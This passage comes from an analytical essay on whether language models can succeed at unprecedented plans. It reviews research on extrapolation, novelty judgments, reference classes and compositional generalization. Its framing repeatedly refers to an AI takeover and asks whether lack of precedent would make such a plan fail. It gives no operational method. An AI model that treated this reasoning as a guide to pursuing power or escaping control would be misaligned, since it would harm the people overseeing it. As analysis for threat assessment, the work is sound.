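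They tested this on eight data sets, seven of images and one of product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a new data set was, they trained a small model to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs came to the constant. They argue that this happens because each layer becomes tuned to the patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed numbers the network adds at each layer dominate. The tendency has exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

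Small networks with unbounded outputs behave differently. Rocha and colleagues trained three on the function *x*² between −3 and 3, and all three fitted it well there. One used GELU, a response curve common in language models, and its output grew only linearly outside that range. In a related run, a GELU network returned about 1,100 at *x* = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. Another network, whose neurons have a maximum response, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Rocha and colleagues accept both patterns. Probabilities cannot grow without limit, and large networks usually contain steps that limit their internal signals.

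This finding supports the argument from lack of precedent better than anything about hulls does. Far enough from its data, a network may stop using the input, and then it could not plan anything. But the finding also suggests a rough check. A language model whose output had drifted all the way to its constant would produce words at their average frequency, whatever the request. A model that gives a coherent and relevant answer to a strange request has therefore not drifted that far, even if the request lies outside every hull.

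The default answer also depends on training. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the default answer is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became stranger, while ordinary classifiers never did.

### Evidence from language models

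The image studies date from 2021 to 2023, and most used small networks and simple labels. Recent work on language models addresses the question only indirectly.

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) reports an experiment on models including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. The researchers blended the lists of numbers that stand for two words, fed the blend to the model, and recorded the probability of a yes or no answer. If a model only blended what it had learned, the probability for a blend should lie between the probabilities for the two words. In about 20 percent of cases, some blend fell outside that range by more than 0.05, so an exact mixture of inputs does not always produce a mixture of their outputs.

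*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method on small models trained on an artificial grammar. It places invented words in the empty space between two word categories and tracks during training which category's usual successor the model predicts. This shows how a model fills a gap in its own representation, though in a language far simpler than English.

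The perturbation paper has results on a kind of distance. Its researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on a modest collection of Wikipedia text and scored its writing higher the more closely it resembled human writing. With standard training, the model scored 0.83 on test text from the same collection and 0.80 on a larger Wikipedia collection, but 0.44 on general web text and 0.11 on stories from Reddit. Scrambling the texts raised the last two scores only to 0.56 and 0.13. The decline fits the idea that distance matters, although stories may be harder to imitate.

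None of the three studies measures how many ordinary requests fall inside a hull. To repeat Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment on a language model, researchers would have to compress its internal representations of unseen texts, check that the compression preserved its predictions, and then test whether the compressed representations fall inside the hull.

### The Novelty Horizon

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* nevertheless treats the convex hull of the training data as a limit on language models in general. It says a model cannot do a task if the task requires an output outside that hull, requires causal reasoning that the learned correlations do not contain, or concerns something that became known only after the training data ended.

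A hull can be defined only in a particular space. The paper mentions word embeddings and features as possible choices, but its main text doesn't choose either or calculate a hull. It argues only in words that its test circuit lies outside the hull, because no mixture of examples about resistors, diodes and noise would reproduce the real measurements. That is probably true, but a mixture of examples would also fail to reproduce nearly any text a model writes, including a correct answer to a new textbook exercise on Ohm's law, a subject the paper places safely inside the hull.

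The researchers asked one model, GPT-5.2, to write a program to generate readings from a short circuit. One prompt gave only basic details of the power supply and equipment, and another added the full procedure, including the diodes that limit the voltage. For a 2.5-volt supply, the real circuit had averaged 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes. The first program produced 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, and the second 0.05 volts and 4.9 amperes. Both were badly wrong, and the model also did badly when asked for the numbers directly. But the first prompt didn't mention the diodes, so an engineer given the same prompt couldn't have allowed for them either.

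The paper's most striking evidence is that the generated data obeyed Ohm's law too well. The recorded resistance differed from voltage divided by current by about 10^−17 ohms, compared with about 0.006 ohms in the real data. The paper concludes that the model could not represent voltage and current as separate noisy measurements. But its appendix describes a typical program that adds separate noise to voltage and current, then divides voltage by current to get resistance. Calculating resistance this way makes the difference zero apart from rounding, even for real readings, so the test doesn't show whether the model understands measurement.

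The design also cannot show that the hull was responsible for a failure, because the paper holds that the circuit meets all three conditions at once. The paper predicts that models will do well below 0.3 volts, where the circuit should behave simply, and collapse above that. But all the real measurements were above 0.3 volts, so there are none to check the model against in the easy case. The physical law used as the standard also fitted the real voltages slightly worse than a constant would have. The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 simulated an unusual circuit badly, but it gives no reason to attribute this to the hull, and one circuit and one model are too few to support a claim about every language model.

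The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. It explicitly stops short of claiming that language models can never generate new data, and it proposes having a model translate a description of an experiment into settings for a physics simulator, which would then produce the numbers. The paper does not count that combination as a pure language model, so even by its own account the limit would not apply to a model that can run the right simulation software.

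## What fixes the level at which novelty is judged?

Whether a case lies inside a hull, or close to known examples, depends on how someone has turned it into numbers. Whether it has a precedent similarly depends on the level of description, which is how coarsely one describes the case, from its exact wording up to its overall strategy. Every act is unprecedented if described in enough detail, because no earlier act involved the same people at the same place and time. Even a takeover by AI systems has many precedents under a description as broad as "gaining power". Anyone making the argument from lack of precedent therefore needs a reason to prefer one level to another.

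### Why counting features is not enough

Counting the features a plan shares with earlier plans cannot establish whether it is new without a choice of level. Satosi Watanabe proved that, by a plain count of features, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. He called this the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story.

Three events are enough to show why. Take a wedding in Paris in May, a wedding in Rome in June, and a burglary in Paris in June. There are eight ways to form a class from them:

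- the empty class;
- three classes with one event each;
- three classes with two events each, namely the weddings, the events in Paris and the events in June;
- the class of all three.

The two weddings share exactly two classes, the class of weddings and the class of everything. The Paris wedding and the burglary also share two, the class of events in Paris and the class of everything. The other wedding and the burglary share two as well. By this count, the Paris wedding is no more like the other wedding than it is like the burglary.

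The same reasoning applies to any number of objects *n*. A class that contains two given objects may include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2, so 2^(*n*−2) of the 2^*n* classes contain both. That is a quarter, whichever two objects one picks. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the same argument in 1972, in a passage that Blumson quotes in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* Goodman counted seven classes for three objects because he left out the empty one, but each pair still shares two classes, since the empty class has no members.

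Saying that being a wedding matters more than taking place in June gives one feature more weight than another before any comparison begins. A caterer would agree with that weighting, but a police chief planning summer shifts might not. The theorem shows that nobody can make such comparisons without weighting some features more than others.

Blumson rejects other ways to avoid the argument's conclusion. The argument works just as well with three objects, so the problem isn't the infinite number of possible features, as some philosophers claim. Others deny that every class corresponds to a real property, but Blumson argues that many versions of this view, if followed through, still make all pairs of things equally similar. He ends up weighting properties by how natural or important they are. Goodman had already objected that importance shifts with context and interest. That is a serious problem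 for anyone who wants a single measure of similarity for all purposes, but less so if they have a particular question in mind.

### Grue and the choice of a reference class

Goodman's better-known puzzle concerns which descriptions we may extend from past cases to future ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates it with emeralds. Every emerald examined so far has been green. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has therefore also been grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for an emerald first examined after that date.

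We can't rule out "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. Somebody who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) as basic words would have to mention the date to define "green". The two languages are exactly symmetrical, so their form gives no reason to prefer ours. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

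The same thing happens with a model's record. Suppose a model has planned a hundred weddings, none with more than 200 guests, and all of them went well. This record fits "this model can plan weddings" and "this model can plan weddings for up to 200 guests and fails at larger ones" equally well. A sceptic and an optimist can therefore accept the same record and disagree about whether the model can plan a wedding for 2,000.

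Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so we should prefer "green" when the two lead to conflicting predictions. This describes how people choose well, but entrenchment reflects the history of human language. The cases where a model succeeds may differ from those where it fails in ways that people have no common word for. People think of adding two 5-digit numbers and adding two 35-digit numbers as the same operation, but the experiments below show that the difference matters a great deal for some models.

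In probability, the choice of level appears as the reference class problem. To estimate how likely something is, one counts how often it happened in a class of similar cases, and different classes give different answers. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo with an audience of 1,000, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the audience paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only person there who is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent based on the whole audience, 10 percent based on the Scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians.

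The numbers in this example happen to settle whether Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so at least one of them is both. Alfred is the only person who is both, so he paid. If eleven people had paid, we could not tell whether he had. Information about how the classes overlap can sometimes decide a case that none of the class averages could.

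Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Anyone estimating how likely an unprecedented plan is to work therefore still has to choose a reference class, however they define probability.

### Shared structure and shared surface

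Psychologists have a more definite proposal about which features to weight. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguishes attributes, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). When people compare an atom to the solar system, they keep relations such as "revolves around" and drop attributes such as "yellow". The distinction gives four kinds of comparison.

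| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Gentner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another solar system and ours |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom and the solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower and the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee and the solar system |

The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but in the analogy between the solar system and the atom, only "more massive" carries over to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner attributes this to mass being part of a connected system of relations. Changing the masses in the solar system would change which body revolves around which, whereas the temperatures don't affect the orbits. She calls this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle.

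For plans, the theory distinguishes surface novelty from strategy-level novelty. Surface novelty is a change in names, wording, targets or numbers that leaves the plan's structure the same. Strategy-level novelty is a change in that structure, meaning which kinds of step the plan uses and how they depend on each other. For a planner who has worked only in Paris, a wedding in Lisbon has surface novelty. A wedding where the guests cook for each other, and so must receive their ingredients before they travel, has strategy-level novelty.

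The distinction is useful, but the level still has to be chosen. Gentner intends her representations to reflect how people understand a situation, and she notes that in logic one can always rewrite a relation as an attribute. Two analysts could therefore represent the same plan differently and disagree about its structure. A change in a number can also force a change in structure. The number of guests is an attribute of a wedding, but a wedding for 2,000 may need several kitchens and someone to coordinate them, which a wedding for 50 does not.

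A shared structure also doesn't guarantee that someone who has solved one problem will solve the other. Gick and Holyoak (1980) tested this in *Analogical Problem Solving*. Participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. They were then given the radiation problem, in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Rays and soldiers have hardly any attributes in common, but the two solutions have the same structure.

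Participants tended to find the solution if the experimenters told them the story might help. Without the hint they rarely did, even though they had just read the story. They could evidently apply the solution, so their difficulty was noticing that it was relevant.

Comparing two stories made transfer more likely. In a later experiment, some participants read two stories with this kind of solution and wrote down what the stories had in common. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount that participants whose descriptions captured the key parts of the solution more fully were more likely to transfer it, with or without a hint. So the level at which people described the stories affected whether they could use them to solve a new problem.

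Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a more natural test by Trench and Minervino. They asked people to argue a point in a scenario that had the same structure as a scene from a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent of people used the film in their argument, compared with 30 percent when it did not. Surface similarity more than doubled the rate even with films that people had chosen to watch, which counts against some critics' suspicion that the laboratory stories made people look worse at analogy than they are.

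Gentner adds that experts are better at retrieving cases that share only structure. A problem can therefore be familiar to an expert and new to a beginner who has read about the same cases. A hint can even make a new problem familiar to the same person.

### How patent examiners judge novelty

Patent examiners face the same problem when they decide whether an invention is new, and patent law gives them a procedure for it. In the United States, the applicant lists the elements of the invention in a claim. The examiner first looks for a single earlier document that contains every element, arranged in the same way, and if there is one, the invention is not new.

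An applicant can easily pass this test by adding details to the claim until no single document contains them all, just as any act can be made unprecedented by describing it in enough detail. The examiner therefore also asks whether the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and may combine several documents to decide. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court considered a patent on an adjustable accelerator pedal with an electronic sensor. Both components already existed, and the court found the combination obvious. It reasoned that combining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious when it only produces predictable results.

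The two tests correspond to two versions of the argument from lack of precedent. Even if the training data contains no complete example of a plan, this rules out little if every part is familiar and the parts fit together predictably. The sceptic has to show that the plan fails the stricter test too.

The comparison has limits. The person of ordinary skill is imaginary, and the law presumes that this person knows all the relevant earlier documents. A combination might therefore be obvious to this person even if a particular engineer would never think of it. An obvious idea can also be hard to carry out. A question about what a model could do has to be judged against the model itself instead of an imaginary person.

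### A level that predicts success

For judging a model's abilities, the most useful level is the one at which being "the same kind of case" predicts that that particular model will succeed. People disagree about whether a plan is "really" new because they have different purposes. When the purpose is to predict what a model can do, its successes and failures show which differences matter.

Roth and Tolbert mention the philosopher Wesley Salmon's condition that a good reference class should be homogeneous, meaning that no further division of the class changes the probability of the outcome. Here the outcome is the model's success, so a group of tasks is a single kind for a given model if no other feature that one could check beforehand makes much difference to its success rate.

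Suppose a model trained only on small weddings in France is tested on planning four kinds of wedding. It succeeds at 90 percent of small French weddings, 88 percent of small Japanese ones, 41 percent of large French ones and 39 percent of large Japanese ones. For this model, small weddings are one kind, and the country hardly matters. That grouping is based on the model's results, even if a human planner would have expected Japanese customs to be the real novelty. A second model with the same training might manage large French weddings and fail at small Japanese ones, in which case novelty would be judged at a different level for that model.

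By the same criterion, distance from known examples measures how new an image is to a network better than the convex hull does, because distance predicted mistakes better in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments.

"This model" has to include the conditions under which the model is used. The participants in the radiation experiment did much better with a hint, and a model may likewise do better with a different prompt, a set of tools or more attempts. Anyone who wants to know what a determined user could do with a model should test it under the conditions that user would provide.

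A low success rate does not always mean that a task is new to the model, because the task may just be hard. In the wedding example, one could train another copy of the model on large weddings. If that copy also succeeded at only about 40 percent of them, the cause would be difficulty rather than lack of precedent. The cause matters to the sceptic, who attributes the failure to lack of precedent, but not to a forecaster who only wants to know whether the model will succeed.

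Researchers have already had a dispute of this kind about language models. Gentner describes a study by Webb and colleagues in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, did well on a set of analogy problems. Lewis and Mitchell then gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 similar problems that were not in the training data, and both models did substantially worse than people. A person would see the same kind of problem in both sets, but for those two models, both long outdated, success on one set did not predict success on the other.

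### Is the criterion circular?

The criterion might seem circular. If "the same kind of case" simply meant "a case that the model gets right", then belonging to the kind would predict success perfectly, but only by definition, so it wouldn't explain the success.

Two rules prevent this. First, the features that define a kind must be checkable before the model makes its attempt, as the number of guests is. That excludes "weddings that this model plans well". Second, testers must choose the grouping on one set of cases and check it on another. With enough features, some grouping will fit any record by chance, but a grouping that fits only by chance will usually fail on new cases. Similarly, doctors may discover groups of patients from how they respond to a drug, but the groups are useful only if a blood test before treatment can identify their members.

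The rules do not solve the grue problem. A tester could still propose that the model plans weddings well until next January and badly after that, and every check before January would fit this hypothesis. Most people would dismiss it because nothing about the model is due to change in January. That judgement relies on some knowledge of how models work as well as on the record, and so does the criterion. But all learning from experience has this problem, and it gives the sceptic no special advantage.

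### Can we know the level only afterwards?

Another objection is that the criterion can only be applied too late. If the only way to find out whether a plan was too new for the model is to attempt it, the criterion doesn't help anyone who wants to prevent the attempt.

This is wrong for tasks that come up many times. Roth and Tolbert show how to choose between rival groupings before the case of interest arrives. Suppose two ways of grouping weddings disagree most about small Japanese weddings, with one predicting a success rate of 85 percent and the other 45 percent. Testers can then give the model a batch of those weddings. Because the predictions are 40 points apart, at least one must be wrong by 20 points or more, whatever the true rate is. If the model succeeds at 88 percent of the batch, the second grouping has failed the test.

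Roth and Tolbert describe a procedure that corrects the losing prediction and repeats the comparison. Each correction reduces the average squared error by at least a certain amount, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the process must eventually stop. When it does, the two sets of predictions nearly agree on nearly all cases. In their example, the goal is agreement to within 5 percentage points on 95 percent of cases. Starting from reasonably accurate predictions, this takes on the order of 34,000 cases, which is few for machine learning.

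The guarantee covers only cases from the same source as the tests, but the tests do not have to resemble the training data. Testers can invent kinds of weddings that the model has never seen, and vary one feature at a time to find out which changes make it fail. They can therefore learn a fair amount in advance about what is new to the model.

The objection is right about a single event with nothing comparable to test. Roth and Tolbert say that their method does not solve the problem for individual predictions. Nobody can run even one takeover as a test, let alone 34,000. Testers can try the steps separately and in harmless combinations, but to draw conclusions about the whole from those trials, they have to assume which combinations are the same kind of case. The sceptic who argues that "no model has done this before, so this one would fail" also makes an assumption of this kind, which is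 that the lack of precedent predicts failure.

### What a record of successes can show

Even a perfect record of past answers does not establish which rule produced them. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, take the argument for this from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks you for 68 plus 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. You should then have answered 5. All your past sums fit both rules, so nothing in your record shows that you meant "plus".

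Barman and colleagues conclude that no finite set of test results, even on cases unlike the training data, can establish that a model has learned a rule. The logic is sound, but it applies to people as well. Kripke's own answer was that one continuation is correct because a community keeps correcting its members. Barman and colleagues reply that a speaker is continually corrected in this way, while a model in a test is given a fixed list of questions. That is a fair criticism of fixed tests. But the lack of proof that a model follows the rule is not evidence that it follows another one, and we need only good evidence to predict the next thousand cases.

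Their experiments give the better reason for caution. They tested ten open models, including versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. These models are well behind the strongest ones of 2026, so the results illustrate the method better than they show the limits of current AI. In one experiment, a model read a school mathematics problem and wrote a general formula for it. It then had to apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure but a different story and numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Direct" means solving the second problem without the formula, and "larger numbers" means applying the formula to the most extended range of quantities.

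| Model | Direct | With its own formula | With its own formula, larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6 | 86.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |

The two models scored nearly the same on direct answers but differed by 15 points on the formula test. The larger numbers are clearly surface novelty, since the formula stays the same, but they halved the success rate of the better model, Qwen3-32B. Most of that drop came from trouble carrying out the calculation rather than from a failure to see the structure. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula, it got 181 right with ordinary numbers but only 90 with the larger ones.

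In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave the models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to apply it step by step. Qwen3-32B got 90 percent of the 5-digit sums right and 39 percent of the 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82 percent to zero. Barman and colleagues take such declines as a sign that the models have not fully mastered the rule.

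A simple calculation suggests that random slips could explain much of the first model's decline. If it slipped on about 2 percent of the steps, it would get 90 percent of the 5-digit sums right and about 48 percent of the 35-digit sums, not far above the 39 percent it achieved. A person adding long numbers without checking would show a similar decline and still know how to add. The same calculation predicts 25 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, so its fall to zero needs another explanation.

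But the written steps count against the milder reading. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums with 5 digits, only 24 had written steps that followed the rule correctly. The other 66 had the right total despite incorrect steps, so the model's success with short numbers is weaker evidence about long ones than its score alone would be taken to show. A model's method can therefore matter as much as its score. Engineers trust a pocket calculator with sums that nobody has ever entered because they know how its circuit works, and would trust it less if they had only a list of its past answers.

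## Can a model carry out a new combination of familiar steps?

A plan can be new as a whole even when every step in it is familiar. Researchers use "composition" to mean joining separately learned steps into a whole that never appeared in training. A model that composes well does not need a precedent for the whole plan, so the sceptic would have to point to an unfamiliar step or an unfamiliar way of joining steps.

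### Counting the combinations

Simple counting suggests that language models must sometimes combine skills in new ways. There are about 8 × 10^12 different sets of five skills that can be chosen from 1,000. Suppose the training text has 10 trillion words, or 100 billion passages of 100 words. If each passage used exactly five skills, the text would cover at most about 1 percent of the sets.

That margin is smaller than it looks, because a passage that uses ten skills contains 252 sets of five. If every passage used ten skills, the same amount of text could in principle cover every set. But with 10,000 skills to choose from, there are about 8 × 10^17 sets, and the same amount of ten-skill text would cover at most 0.003 percent of them.

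Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, consider sets of four skills drawn from tens of thousands. They argue that a model competent at even a tenth of the possible combinations must have become competent at some that it never saw in training. They use this argument against the view that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training text.

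They also prove that as models and their training data grow, competence at combinations of skills should improve almost as fast as competence at single skills. The proof assumes that larger models get better at predicting text at the observed rate, and that writers pick skills at random. Real writers have habits, so the theorem may be too optimistic about rare combinations.

Most possible combinations are missing from the training text, but this doesn't show that most requests are new, because people mostly ask for combinations that others have already written about. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Skill-Mix, which avoids this problem by naming several skills and asking a model for a text that combines them. If the skills are chosen at random, most of the sets will be ones that nobody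 has used together.

### Recasting a new input as a combination

Numbers can be combined in the same way as skills. In *Learning to Extrapolate*, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) proposed rewriting an input outside the range of the data as a familiar input plus a familiar difference. Suppose a model has learned *x*² from inputs between 0 and 10 and must predict the value for 14. This is extrapolation on the number line, but 14 is 9 + 5, and the data contain both the input 9 and many pairs of inputs that differ by 5, such as 2 and 7, so only the pairing of 9 with a difference of 5 is new.

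If *a* is the familiar input and *d* is the difference, then (*a* + *d*)² = *a*² + 2*ad* + *d*². A model that has learned what *a* and *d* each contribute can combine them to get 81 + 90 + 25 = 196, which is correct. The method works here because the answer is a sum of a few terms, each a function of *a* multiplied by a function of *d*. If the true curve went flat above 12, the model could not learn this from the data, and the recast prediction would be wrong.

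Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, give the corresponding condition for language. Every part of a test sentence and every rule for joining parts must occur somewhere in training, but that combination of them must not. For example, someone who understands "walk and jump twice" and "turn left and run" should be able to follow "jump twice and turn left".

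A model can meet that condition and still fail. Fu and Liu trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to imitate correct responses to short commands of this kind. It then got only 12 percent of longer commands exactly right. When they added reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones, accuracy rose to between 18 and 23 percent, depending on the reward.

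### Harder problems, combined skills and changed strategies

A problem can also be new without being a new combination of familiar steps. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguished three kinds of generalization in mathematics, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. They wrote programs that generate 40 types of problem, to control exactly what a model had practised.

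| Kind | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | Do the same for a 12-sided figure |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that a few given letters can form, case by case | Count the *n*-letter words when there are *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters |

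In principle, a solver can still go case by case on the last test problem, but the number of cases grows with *n*. Counting all 3^*n* words and subtracting the three that would need *n* copies of one letter is much quicker. To do this, the solver has to drop a method that has always worked and count the words that are not allowed.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 problems at a time. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30 percent and rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the training difficulty and by 8 points on harder problems.

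The model did much worse when it had to combine skills. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose above 69 percent, but accuracy on most combined problems rose by about 6 points or less, and it didn't improve at all on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but only because the old method still worked on some of the easier variants. In another, the model scored 70 percent before training and 30 points lower after practicing the familiar method.

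These results come from a small model from 2024, and AI systems have since produced new research mathematics. The results also depend on what the training rewarded. Using the familiar method or one skill at a time was enough to get the reward, so training did not encourage the model to look for another method or practise combining skills.

### Does reinforcement learning teach composition?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether the missing incentive explains the poor results on combined skills. They invented 25 functions that alter a string of letters, for example by removing the vowels or reversing the order, and gave them meaningless names like "func_16". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B what each function does, then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways, using only some of the functions. The table gives the percentage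 of correct answers when the copies had to combine the remaining functions.

| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25 | Near 0 |
| Imitating correct solutions for pairs of functions | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64 | About 30 |

After training with rewards for pairs, the model also solved about 15 percent of four-function problems, up from 1 percent. Before this training, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination altogether, for instance by applying only one function. Afterwards it never did this, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

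On five-function problems, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the original model grew from 4 points with one attempt each to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. This is evidence against the objection that reinforcement learning only makes a model quicker to give answers it would have found anyway in enough attempts, because the lead should then have shrunk as both models got more attempts.

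The skill of composing also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17 to 35 percent, though the model had practised only the basic two-number step of Countdown. A copy that had not learned that step failed completely.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got a less favourable result with an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their problems used arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols replace the numbers from 0 to 10. One copy of the model first learned to imitate solutions to a set of problems that included some with two parts, where the second part requires the answer to the first. The other copy imitated only solutions to single problems. Both then received reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts.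 The first copy improved a great deal, but the second did not improve at all, although it could already do each part.

The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. A likely reason for the difference is how often each model succeeded at the start. The training method in these studies compares several answers to the same problem. As Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Composition-RL*, each answer is scored as

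(its reward − the average reward in the group) / the standard deviation of the rewards.

If every answer in the group is wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose a model answers a two-part problem correctly one time in ten. A group of 16 answers, the size that Yuan and colleagues used, will contain at least one correct answer about 81 percent of the time. If another model answers a five-part problem correctly one time in a thousand, a group of eight, the size used in *Select and Improve*, will contain a correct answer less than 1 percent of the time.

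These success rates are invented, but they fit the designs of the two experiments. Yuan and colleagues gave rewards starting with problems that combined two functions, which the model had a realistic chance of solving, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems of three to five parts. Rerunning the second experiment with rewards for two-part problems would test this explanation.

Ma and Anand (2026) report a similar failure in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. Their models wrote small programs to transform coloured grids. A model trained to imitate only single-step programs solved none of the two-step problems, even after reinforcement learning. Adding 250 two-step examples to the imitation stage raised the share solved within 64 attempts to about 34 percent.

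The examples had to require two steps, though. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in the system, so a model can learn that example without composing anything. In a comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, learning from examples with no such shortcut led to 18.3 percent success, and learning from examples with shortcuts led to 0.6 percent.

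Researchers still disagree about how far the ability extends beyond the trained length. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, practice at combining two functions also helped the model combine three and four. Ma and Anand found hardly any such effect. In their experiments, reinforcement learning let the model solve more two-step problems but none with more steps.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separated length from structure. They grouped Countdown solutions by shape, then removed the shape *A*/*B* + *C* and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. Small Qwen2.5 models still learned to solve puzzles that needed the missing shapes.

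Before training, the models could already write these shapes, but they hardly ever used one on a puzzle that called for it, even with 512 times the attempts used in training. They learned when a known shape applies. In another experiment, Krishnamurthy and colleagues similarly found that a model that had seen two methods, working forwards and working backwards, learned which kind of problem suited each, and its accuracy rose from 47 to 96 percent. Models that had seen only one method never found the other.

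A September 2026 study by He and colleagues compared practice on single steps with practice on whole tasks. The steps were operations on data structures (ways of organising information in a computer), such as inserting an item into a list. Practice on single insertions and deletions did little for tasks that chained many of them, but practice on chains also improved the single operations. The same pattern appeared in a small trial where models called software tools. Practice on chains helped only modestly when the new task also required an unfamiliar skill.

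Training on composed problems also helps with realistic tasks. Xu and colleagues joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number needed in the other. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the original problems and another on the same number of joined problems. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the copy trained on joined problems averaged 48 percent, compared with 25 percent for the copy trained on the originals.

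The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. In all these experiments, models trained only on isolated steps learned little or nothing about combining them, while training that included short combinations usually helped. A large language model has a large advantage over models that had never seen two steps joined, because its training text is full of multi-step work. It is still unclear how far such a model can go beyond the combinations it has seen, especially with skills that people rarely use together.

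### Splitting a task so that each call is familiar

In those experiments, the model had to keep the whole task in one long stretch of text. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab gave part of that work to a harness, an ordinary program around the model. The harness stores the material outside the model. The model writes short pieces of code that split the material into parts, send each part to a fresh copy of a model, and combine the answers.

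Suppose somebody has to find out from 2,000 letters which wedding guests are vegetarian. A model that reads all the letters at once has to process a text far longer than any it was trained on. With a harness, the main model writes a loop that sends the letters one at a time to copies of the model. Each copy sees one short letter, and the main model sees only a brief instruction and some code, which look much the same for 20 letters as for 2,000.

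Zhang and colleagues call such a task locally in-distribution, meaning that the task as a whole is new but each model call receives a familiar, solvable input. They use "in-distribution" loosely to include any input the model can handle reliably, even if it comes from a different source than the training data.

They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the model trained on texts of up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and was tested on texts of 2 to 4 million. With the harness, scores on the long versions rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones.

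The training also carried over to new subject matter. A model trained to find documents with a similar writing style got better at finding similar mathematics problems, and one trained to sort posts by the opinion they expressed got better at finding errors in records of chatbot conversations. This is surface novelty in the previous section's terms, because the content changed but the same way of splitting the work still applied. The researchers chose the pairs of tasks because they shared a structure.

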